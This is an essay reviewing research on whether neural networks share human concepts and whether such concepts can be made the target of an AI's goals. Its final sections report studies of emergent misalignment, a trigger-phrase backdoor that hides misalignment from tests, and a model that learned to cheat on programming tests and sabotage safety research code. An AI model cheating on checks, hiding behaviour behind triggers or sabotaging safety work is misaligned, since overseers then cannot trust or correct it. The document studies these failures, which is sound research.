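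They also found that recent language models no longer followed the original trend on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, think poor captions are hiding this trend. Across the 21 language models they studied, the correlation between general knowledge test scores and agreement was 0.46 with the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with careful descriptions written by people. Shortening those descriptions to a tenth of their length lowered the correlation only to 0.59. Mathematics test scores had no significant relationship with agreement.

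So the trend probably continues, but Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items at a time, which measures only coarse agreement. With good captions, their best pairs of image and language models scored a little above 0.3, while pairs of models of the same kind scored about 0.5. These scores look like the partial overlap that *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* predicts. That overlap is probably enough to separate oaks from cars, but deciding whether a plastic ficus belongs with a bonsai requires a finer distinction.

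### Translation without a dictionary

If two networks share enough structure, it should be possible to translate between them without examples of matching points. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) presents vec2vec, which does this for models that turn passages of text into embeddings. It needs no passage that both models have embedded. One small component converts a model's embeddings into a common format, a shared network processes them, and another component converts the result into the second model's format. The system is trained to recover an embedding after translating it to the other model's format and back, and to make the two models' embeddings indistinguishable in the common format.

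This evidence goes further than neighbour scores because it produces a translation, and one short enough for a network to learn, unlike the ones Yudkowsky worries about. But the models on both sides learned from text that people wrote. The method also translates whole passages, and a translation that is good for typical passages could still blur the boundary of a particular category.

### Features that change with the seed

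A team that wanted to define an AI system's goal in terms of "tree" would need to find that concept inside the network. Single numbers in a representation often have no clear meaning, so researchers train a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*. It converts each representation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zeros, then reconstructs the original from that list. Researchers hope that each entry in the list, called a *feature*, will correspond to one concept.

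Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders on the same data from the same language model and changed only the random starting weights. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features across runs. They found that features differed between runs in three language models and with several autoencoder designs, though some designs were more stable than others.

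This is weaker evidence against shared categories than it may appear, because the language model was the same in every run and so its categories can't have changed. The runs differed in how they listed those categories, much as one system can store a tree's height and girth while another stores their sum and difference. The result is a problem for anyone who wants to pick a feature from the list and maximise it, because the next run may not produce that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a list of features is a useful way to break up a representation, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

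Networks can behave the same way even when their internal representations are misaligned. Koepke and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 that report examples, one by Smith and co-authors and one by Kumar and co-authors.

### Comparisons with people

Agreement among networks would help the tree team little if the networks all disagreed with people. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) describes a common test in which people see three objects and pick the one least like the other two. The standard collection of human answers has 4.7 million judgements by 12,340 people about pictures of 1,854 objects. To test a network, researchers find the two objects whose embeddings are closest and count the third as the network's choice. Random guessing would match the human answer a third of the time.

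The test measures whether a network weights properties as people do, a question the ugly duckling theorem leaves open. The 4.7 million judgements cover fewer than one in 200 of the about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854.

The weight a network gives to each feature can also depend on the question. *The in-context inductive biases of vision-language models differ across modalities* (2025) tested a model on sets of objects in which one had a unique shape and another had a unique colour. The model almost always chose one of those two. With four or more objects, its preferences were fairly consistent. With three, it leaned more towards shape, and the difference between the input formats reversed, for no obvious reason. The standard test also uses three objects, so its results may not carry over to larger sets.

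*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) compared people with two older language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on 4,442 words. The models matched people well in areas such as emotion, but less well on how people sense or handle things. GPT-4, which had also trained on images, did better than GPT-3.5.

At face value, this counts against Yudkowsky's moderate position, which predicts nearly the opposite. But people write about their feelings so much that a model can learn how they rate "grief" from text alone, whether or not it would form the concept on its own.

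### The shared-data confound

The same problem affects nearly all the results so far. Image networks also learn from people, who usually photograph a recognisable object near the middle of the frame and sometimes add labels or captions. Two networks may therefore agree because they found the same structure in the world or because they learned the same categories from us.

Human categories also enter through the test data. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the network and its input data, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why representations agree. In the Wikipedia test, people chose each picture to illustrate a topic and wrote a caption about it. Two pictures of churches have similar captions partly because the writers already had the category "church".

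The tree team needs a system with their category and may not care where that category came from. But as with "green" and "grue", categories that a system inherits from human text are much weaker evidence about systems that learn in other ways, or that go on learning long after they have absorbed what people wrote. Copying also can't settle cases that people haven't written about, such as whether some new kind of artificial plant is a tree. In those cases, the network's answer will depend on how it extends what it copied.

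### Molecules, proteins and galaxies

Better tests use data less shaped by human categories. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some process a molecule as a string of symbols, others as the positions of its atoms. Many of the models that use atomic positions learned to predict simulated energies and forces, which are physical quantities rather than labels people give to things.

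Agreement between string models and atom-position models was lower than between models of the same type, but higher than any previously found between image and language models. For proteins, agreement between models of the sequence and models of the folded structure was nearly twice that of the best pairs of string and atom-position models for small molecules. Models that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model.

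This is the best evidence here that the world contributes something beyond human labels, but it has two limitations. The molecules in the main comparison were all close to their most stable shapes, so the string and the atom positions contained mostly the same information. Training data also influenced the representations more than architecture did. One model trained on small organic molecules differed from nearly all the models trained on materials, including one with a very similar architecture.

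When Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained on materials a set of very different molecules, nearly all of the models produced representations that contained little information. By global measures, the models agreed more on these molecules than on familiar materials, because they all missed the same distinctions. High agreement on unfamiliar inputs can therefore mean either that networks capture the same distinctions or that they miss the same ones, and one has to check their predictions to tell which.

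Galaxies provide another test because people don't arrange them as they often arrange the subjects of photographs. In *The Platonic Universe*, Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues (2025) tested eleven families of models, most of them trained on everyday images and text, on observations of the same galaxies from different instruments. They fitted *linear probes* (weighted sums of the numbers in a representation) to predict each galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift (the stretching of its light, which indicates distance). Larger models generally did better, with rank correlations between size and accuracy of 0.51 and 0.59 for the two telescopes. As accuracy rose, representations agreed more about which galaxies were close neighbours, but their global agreement didn't increase. The pattern held even between images and spectra, which have almost no low-level statistics in common.

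The obvious explanation for agreement between an image and a spectrum is that both record the same galaxy. But most of the image models still used features learned from everyday photographs, so their training data reflected human categories even though the test data did not.

Smith and Sourav (2026), in *Gestalt*, combined 22 such models into a single representation. It beat all 22 on 19 of 21 measures of galaxies' properties and shapes, and adding more varied models improved it further. They treat each model as a noisy view of one common structure. The improvement fits that account, since combining models averages out noise, but it would also fit if the models had learned only some of the same things and each added information the others lacked.

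### Same neighbours, different boundaries

Duraphe, Kannappan and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics*, tested whether matching neighbours are enough for a prediction to transfer from one view of a galaxy to another. Across 36 models, neighbours matched more often than chance would produce in all 139 comparisons. For one pair of surveys, they then fitted a linear probe for redshift to a model's representations of images from one survey and applied it, unchanged, to the same model's representations of images from the other.

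R², the measure of success, is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The mean R² was 0.503 within a survey, but every score across surveys was negative, with a median of −1.43.

For example, suppose a model places three galaxies at 1, 2 and 3 when it processes one survey, and at 11, 12 and 13 when it processes the other. Each galaxy has the same neighbours in both, but a rule that converts position into redshift for the first survey will be badly wrong for the second.

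The failure in this example is shallow because subtracting ten repairs it. Duraphe and colleagues deliberately allowed no such repairs, and they cite other work in which adapting a model to a new survey improved its predictions. Their result therefore doesn't show that the information was missing, but somebody would have to find the repair, and for rare cases the examples needed to find it may not exist.

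Rare cases also have hardly any effect on the scores. Two networks might arrange 1,024 items identically, except that they put five unusual ones, such as a plastic ficus, in completely different places. Those five items would lose all their shared neighbours. If each also appears on ten other items' neighbour lists in each network, as the average item does, up to 100 lists would lose one shared neighbour out of ten. The total loss would be 5 + 100 × 0.1 = 15, so the average score would fall from 1 to 1 − 15/1,024, or about 0.985. Real pairs of image networks score about 0.5, so such a small drop would not stand out, even if those five items were the only ones where a mistake would be serious.

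Even two identical arrangements wouldn't guarantee identical categories, because something still has to determine where each category ends, as with "play if warm" and "play if sunny".

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a related problem from philosophy, the *disjunction problem*, against the Platonic hypothesis. Suppose something inside a network becomes active for trees and also for plastic ficuses. It might represent "tree" and be wrong about the ficuses, or it might represent "tree or plastic ficus" and be right about both. Knowing what it correlates with doesn't settle which. The paper suggests looking at how the network uses the representation in its tasks.

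Shared geometry is still useful when there is a wide gap between clusters. If oaks are far from telegraph poles in both networks, with nothing in between, almost any boundary through the gap will classify every actual oak and pole correctly. Problems arise with things that lie in the gap, or that the two networks place on opposite sides of it. These are often rare cases, since a gap by definition contains few examples.

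### Separating the world from data and bias

To find out why networks agree, an experiment has to vary one possible cause at a time.

| What changes | What stays the same | What continued agreement would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, training task and random seed | World and training data | These biases are not the main cause |
| Training data, with no shared examples and no human labels | World and bias | Copying the same data is not the main cause |
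| The regularities of a simulated world | Bias and data format | The networks' bias, or the measure itself, is producing the agreement |

The studies above cover parts of the first two rows. Shuffled captions and the untrained networks that Herbst and colleagues include as a baseline reveal agreement that is due to the measure or the architecture. The third row requires a world with *different* regularities, and a shuffled world has none for a network to find.

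A forest in which needles go with cones, and number tags go with straight rows, would work well for testing whether shared concepts come from the world or from a network's bias. Experimenters could give the needle category ninety visible traces and the tag category ten, train small networks of several designs, and then repeat the training with the numbers reversed. If all the networks switched categories together, the world would be responsible. If one design kept grouping by rows in both cases, that design's bias would be responsible.

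The experiment should compare where the networks draw a concept's boundary, rather than use a neighbour score. Before training, the experimenters would set aside rare combinations, such as conifers without tags and tagged trees without needles. They would then use a few ordinary examples to locate "conifer" in one network, fit a translation to a second network using only ordinary examples, and compare the two networks' answers on the rare trees. They would report the score for the rare trees separately, since an average over all trees would hide it. They should also check the answers against the truth, which a simulation provides, to rule out errors that both networks share.

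For a test outside a simulation, cameras could record randomly chosen places at random times, which would remove most human choices about what to record. Researchers could then measure how many labels it takes to recover "tree" from a network trained only on those recordings. A similar test for "harm" would be much harder to score, because people disagree about many unusual cases and there is no simulation to check the answers against.

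## Whether a shared concept can be made the target of an AI's goals

Even if the tree team's system has exactly the category they want, which includes bare larches and excludes plastic ficuses, its goal could still refer to something else, such as the annotators' approval. A team that cares about harm or fairness has a further problem, because the world may not contain a single category for the goal to refer to.

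### Training that finds an existing concept

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* describes how ordinary training might aim a system at human values. Developers first train a network purely to predict. If human values are a natural abstraction, the network will represent them simply, because they help it predict what people do. The developers then train a second system on data about what people want, and give it access to the first network. The second system can score well by using the first network's representation of human values, which is easier than working them out from the data.

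A system that has already learned a set of concepts needs far fewer labels to identify the intended one. About 20 well-chosen yes/no answers are enough to pick one concept out of a million, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. In episode 15 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Wentworth notes that babies learn "apple" from one or two examples. They couldn't do this if they were choosing among all possible ways to classify images.

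But a good predictor probably also has the concept "what an annotator would mark as a tree", which fits the labels at least as well as "tree" does. If the system ends up aiming at trees, its inductive bias must have favored "tree" over the annotator concept.

Wentworth hopes the data are too noisy for the system to learn how people produced them. Imagine a learner that minimises the combined length of its rule and the corrections to that rule. Suppose annotators get 1% of labels wrong, and a model of their habits takes 200 more bits to describe than "tree". If their mistakes are random, modelling the annotators doesn't shorten the corrections. If the mistakes follow a pattern, such as missing every larch in winter, the model saves about 0.08 bits per label, so after about 2,500 labels it gives the shorter total. Collecting more labels of the same kind would then move the system from the right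 goal to the wrong one. But with too few labels, the system can't distinguish "tree" from "tall plant". Wentworth admits that there may be no amount of data that avoids both problems.

Wentworth gives the simple representation stage a 70% chance and the aiming stage 10–20%, which multiply to 7–14%. He gives the whole path about a 10% chance in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

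The failure he stresses comes from trial and error. Most objectives that people try will be bad, so developers will keep the systems that seem to behave well and discard the rest. This process selects for the appearance of good behavior and has no way to detect when that appearance is misleading, which can happen even if the system has no intention to deceive anyone.

Wentworth still finds the path attractive because success would be valuable. A system aimed at a basically correct model of human values could help design its successors without passing on a distorted goal. A system that tries to *look* helpful would design a successor better at fooling people, and the developers wouldn't know which kind of system they had.

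Researchers might instead search the predictor for its representation of human values and build the goal from that. This would avoid relying on annotators, but Wentworth says they don't yet know what sort of object to look for. On AXRP, he argues that people's values apply to the variables in their models of the world, not to the world directly. People cared about trees and windows long before anyone had a concept of quantum fields. So the representation is more likely to be a function of many other concepts than a single variable like "tree".

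### Understanding, specifying and caring

OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) could answer ordinary moral questions sensibly, and people disagreed about what this meant for older worries about AI goals. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) separates three achievements that the debate had conflated: an AI understanding human values, people having a usable function that rates outcomes by those values, and an AI caring about those ratings.

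The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, had treated the rating function as a hard problem in its own right. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this a fairly realistic picture of a badly specified goal. Barnett replies that anyone can now ask a language model whether a flooded room is a good outcome. He claims that GPT-4 can distinguish good outcomes from bad ones almost as well as an average person, and in words that people can check. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about good outcomes.

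This is a change, since nobody had such a function in 2017. But a function good enough for answering questions may not be good enough to maximise. Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) explains why in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that a powerful planner will find plans that fool whoever rates them, and that replacing the human rater with a language model doesn't help.

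High accuracy is little protection against this. Suppose one plan in a million is excellent, and a judge approves every excellent plan but also one in every 10,000 bad plans. The judge assesses 99.99% of plans correctly. But a planner that tries plans at random until the judge approves one will end up with a bad one about 99% of the time, because there are about a hundred approved bad plans for every excellent one.

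### Does reality correct preferences?

Barnett reports MIRI's answer that the hard part was always making an AI care. In the discussion of his essay, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that this should be harder than making it understand, because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against unwanted preferences.

A system that believes larches die every autumn will find its prediction wrong when they bud in April, even if nobody has ever labelled a larch. But a system that wants annotators' approval can predict those buds as well as one that wants trees to survive. Good reasoning also improves beliefs in many fields at once, so a system that is bad at understanding people will probably make mistakes in economics too. Bensinger sees nothing similar for values. A system that has half of human values is under no pressure to acquire the rest. And a system that wants to calculate digits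 of pi will score as well in training as one that wants to serve its developers, if it believes that serving them is the way to get the chance.

A commenter objected that a training score is part of the system's reality. Developers can penalise bad choices just as they penalise false predictions, and the feedback becomes more fine-grained as the system improves. For example, a system that has learned never to lie will score lower if it refuses to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding.

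The objection is right about everything developers can score, so the asymmetry isn't a law of learning, but it remains where they can't score well. A system can use sensors in a forest that nobody visits to correct its beliefs about the forest, but not to find out whether its plan for the forest is what people wanted. If two goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, no penalty can separate them. Accurate concepts therefore don't guarantee the right goals, although they may make those goals easier to reach.

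### The adding machine and the alien actress

Simplicia's best example in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* is a small network that learned modular addition, in which sums wrap round at 59. The network trained on 80% of the 59² = 3,481 possible sums. There are so many ways to fill in the remaining 696 answers that the number of ways has over 1,200 digits, so someone who only counted possibilities would expect the network to get them wrong. Instead it learned a general method of addition and got them right. Simplicia concludes that training successfully targeted modular arithmetic.

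This result refutes the pure counting argument. It is consistent with the no-free-lunch theorems because the network's bias suited the problem. But the intended goal was easy to target here. The training answers were all correct, so "the right sum" and "what the annotator would write" were always the same, and the remaining sums were of the same kind as the training sums.

Doomimir's counterexample is a captive alien who learns to play an obedient character on stage. The script gives the director no evidence about whether the alien will rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had goals before anyone taught her the lines, whereas a network starts as a function that developers fit to data. A commenter on *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* similarly objects that the metaphor assumes a hidden agent inside GPT-4, with goals separate from those of the characters it simulates.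 This objection seems right for a newly initialised network, but it is less reassuring for one that developers keep training after it has learned to predict people, since by then it could acquire a goal such as winning approval and have the skill to hide it.

The two characters also argue about evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants but produced creatures who use contraception. In the earlier dialogue, Simplicia answers that human *behaviour* carried over from the savannah to the city rather well, since people still eat, make friends and tell stories. Doomimir replies that this looks like good generalisation only to someone who already groups behaviours as humans do, and that ice cream and condoms are a catastrophe by the standard of leaving descendants. In *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue by Davis, Simplicia complains that Doomimir refuses on principle to let anyone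 say "We train for X and get X".

That exchange is a version of the ugly duckling problem, because whether two behaviours count as the same depends on which properties matter. The analogy with evolution is also imperfect, because our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not have made it their goal. People who learn the concept today still don't adopt it as a goal, but they learn it after their desires have formed. A language model learns about human values before developers train it to act, as Wentworth's path requires.

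### Do values cluster?

Wentworth accepts that human values aren't a natural abstraction in quite the way trees are. In *Alignment By Default*, he compares them to a tree's branching pattern. "Human" is the natural concept, and having certain values is one part of the information it summarises. The largest source of his uncertainty about the 70% is how to treat such properties.

Some kinds of harm, such as poisoning, seem to cluster well. But calling something a harm also means comparing it with an alternative. A surgeon who amputates a septic leg causes pain and disability but saves the patient's life. The essay *Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* (2025) uses this case to distinguish being nice, which means making people feel better now, from being kind, which means helping them even if it hurts. The nice act is usually also the kind one, so most examples fit both concepts.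 If people rate a system at the end of each conversation, their ratings will tend to favour niceness where the two differ.

"Consent" combines a fact about someone's mind with a convention about what counts as expressing it. Two patients may sign the same form, one mistakenly thinking it is for a blood test. That misunderstanding is real whether or not anybody has a word for it, but the records may not show it. How much a patient must understand is partly up to us. The age of consent, 16 in Britain and 18 in California, is an even clearer convention. Adolescent development has no gap at either birthday, so a system would never find these boundaries from biological data alone, though it would find them easily in statutes.

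"Fairness" seems to be several concepts under one name. If two people earn £90 together, one working six hours and the other three, they could take £45 each, split the money £60 to £30 by hours worked, or give more to whoever needs it more. A learner can represent each rule precisely and predict which one a given person will prefer. But if its designers haven't decided which rule they mean by "fairness", the learner can't discover that from these predictions.

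*Constructing and coordinating around complex boundaries* makes a similar point about the question "Is an embryo a person?", which stands for several other questions, such as when abortion should be legal, whether discarding an embryo in a laboratory is wrong, and how serious it is to end someone's pregnancy by assaulting her. Someone can believe that the attacker took away a future child but that this was not the same as killing a five-year-old, and neither "yes" nor "no" sums up that view.

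The essay also explains why people draw simple boundaries anyway. To enforce a norm together, people must each know what the others will count as breaking it, and know that the others know this too. A rule against discarding any embryo can attract people who would privately draw the line at 7, 30 or 60 days, because all of them can see that it appeals to the rest. The position of such a boundary depends on what people can publicly agree on, so studying embryology would not reveal it.

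Wentworth suggests on AXRP that a word has no natural concept behind it if people who use it keep confusing each other. He doesn't think whales make "fish" fail this test, because a whale, like Davis's dolphins, can belong to two clusters. But he thinks social pressure pushes some words towards being bad abstractions. "Poison" does well on this test, while "fairness" does badly as a single concept, though each of the rules for splitting the £90 does well on its own.

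Conventions are still facts about people, and a system that predicts people will tend to learn them. This answers much of the worry that only a mind like ours could form such categories, but it doesn't settle which fact should be the target. If California changes its age of consent in 2040, "the age in today's law" and "the age in the law at the time" will differ, though every example from before the change fits both. Values in general raise the same problem, because what people say they want, what they choose, and what they would endorse after reflection are different goals, all learnable to some extent. Wentworth scorns the idea that people can simply report what they want, giving the example of someone who claims that kale salad is their favourite food. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (2024), note that researchers who agree on aiming AI at "human values"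 may agree only on the words, because they often leave the meaning of the phrase to intuition.

### Coins and corners

In *goal misgeneralisation*, a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for the wrong goal. Experiments show that this can happen even when the intended category is clear. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past obstacles to reach a coin. The reward depended only on the coin, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but often ran past the coin to the end.

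In another of their experiments, agents learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, they chose the gem. The training data didn't determine whether colour or shape mattered, and the network's bias favoured colour. Such problems are easy to fix once someone notices them. Placing the coin at random in a small percentage of training levels made the CoinRun failure much rarer.

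Such agents may have lacked the intended category, or they may have had it and failed to aim at it. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked inside an agent that had learned to find cheese near the top right corner of mazes. In new mazes it sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. They found eleven channels (groups of numbers inside the network) that tracked the cheese's location, and could partly control where the agent went by changing them. So this agent had a variable for the intended category, and the variable influenced its behaviour, but the agent had also learned to seek the corner.

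These were small networks with no earlier training on text, so they had no human concept of "what the designers want" that could have become their goal. But language models can make similar mistakes. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) showed the model Gopher examples in which an assistant asks for the values of two unknowns and then works out a sum. When a new sum had no unknowns, Gopher still asked questions like "What's 6?" before answering. It had learned to ask a question first, whether or not it needed the information.

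### Insecure code and bad characters

Large language models can also err in the other direction, by learning something much broader than their training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security flaws without telling the user. On eight selected questions about other subjects, the resulting model gave answers hostile to human interests about 20% of the time, for example that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did so on these questions.

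A control experiment showed that the code alone didn't cause this. Training on the same kind of code didn't have this effect when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The original model seems to have learned something closer to "be the kind of assistant that would do this to a user" than "write insecure code". In another version, the assistant in the examples wrote insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. That model gave misaligned answers about half the time with the trigger and less than 0.1% of the time without it, so a test that omitted the phrase would have found almost no misalignment.

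Later experiments produced the same effect with different data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, the same group found a direction in the internal representations of one such model. Removing this direction from models trained on other kinds of bad advice greatly reduced their misaligned answers. This suggests that different narrow datasets had moved the models towards the same broad trait.

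*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) examines why training produces the broad trait when the narrow one fits the examples equally well. The researchers could train a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to add a penalty for changing its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training found the general solution, which fitted the data with a smaller change to the network and was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. This is a measurable inductive bias towards a category that the model already had.

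These results support half of Wentworth's story, since further training did pick up an existing concept. They also count against Bensinger's claim that acquiring some values creates no pressure to acquire others. In models trained on human text, traits seem to come in bundles, presumably because the characters in that text who deceive people about their code or their health tend to be bad in other ways too. These bundles can help designers as well as hurt them. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang et al., 2025) found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. But systems that don't learn from people's writing may lack these bundles, and a model's answers to questions may show which character it is playing rather than what it would pursue.

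*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) provides evidence about actions. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tests and then trained it in real programming environments where it could cheat. The model learned to cheat, and it also tried to sabotage safety research code in 12% of trials, although nothing in its training had rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat-like questions then made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This is close to the failure Wentworth feared, in which feedback selects for good behaviour where people look.

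The most useful result for value specification came from changing the instructions given during training. When they said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, the model still cheated, but the broader misalignment fell by 75–90%. The rewarded actions were much the same, so the difference must have come from how the model categorised them. Designers can therefore influence which category training targets by telling the model what its behaviour means. But they need to know that an environment rewards cheating, and developers often discover such flaws only after a model has exploited them.
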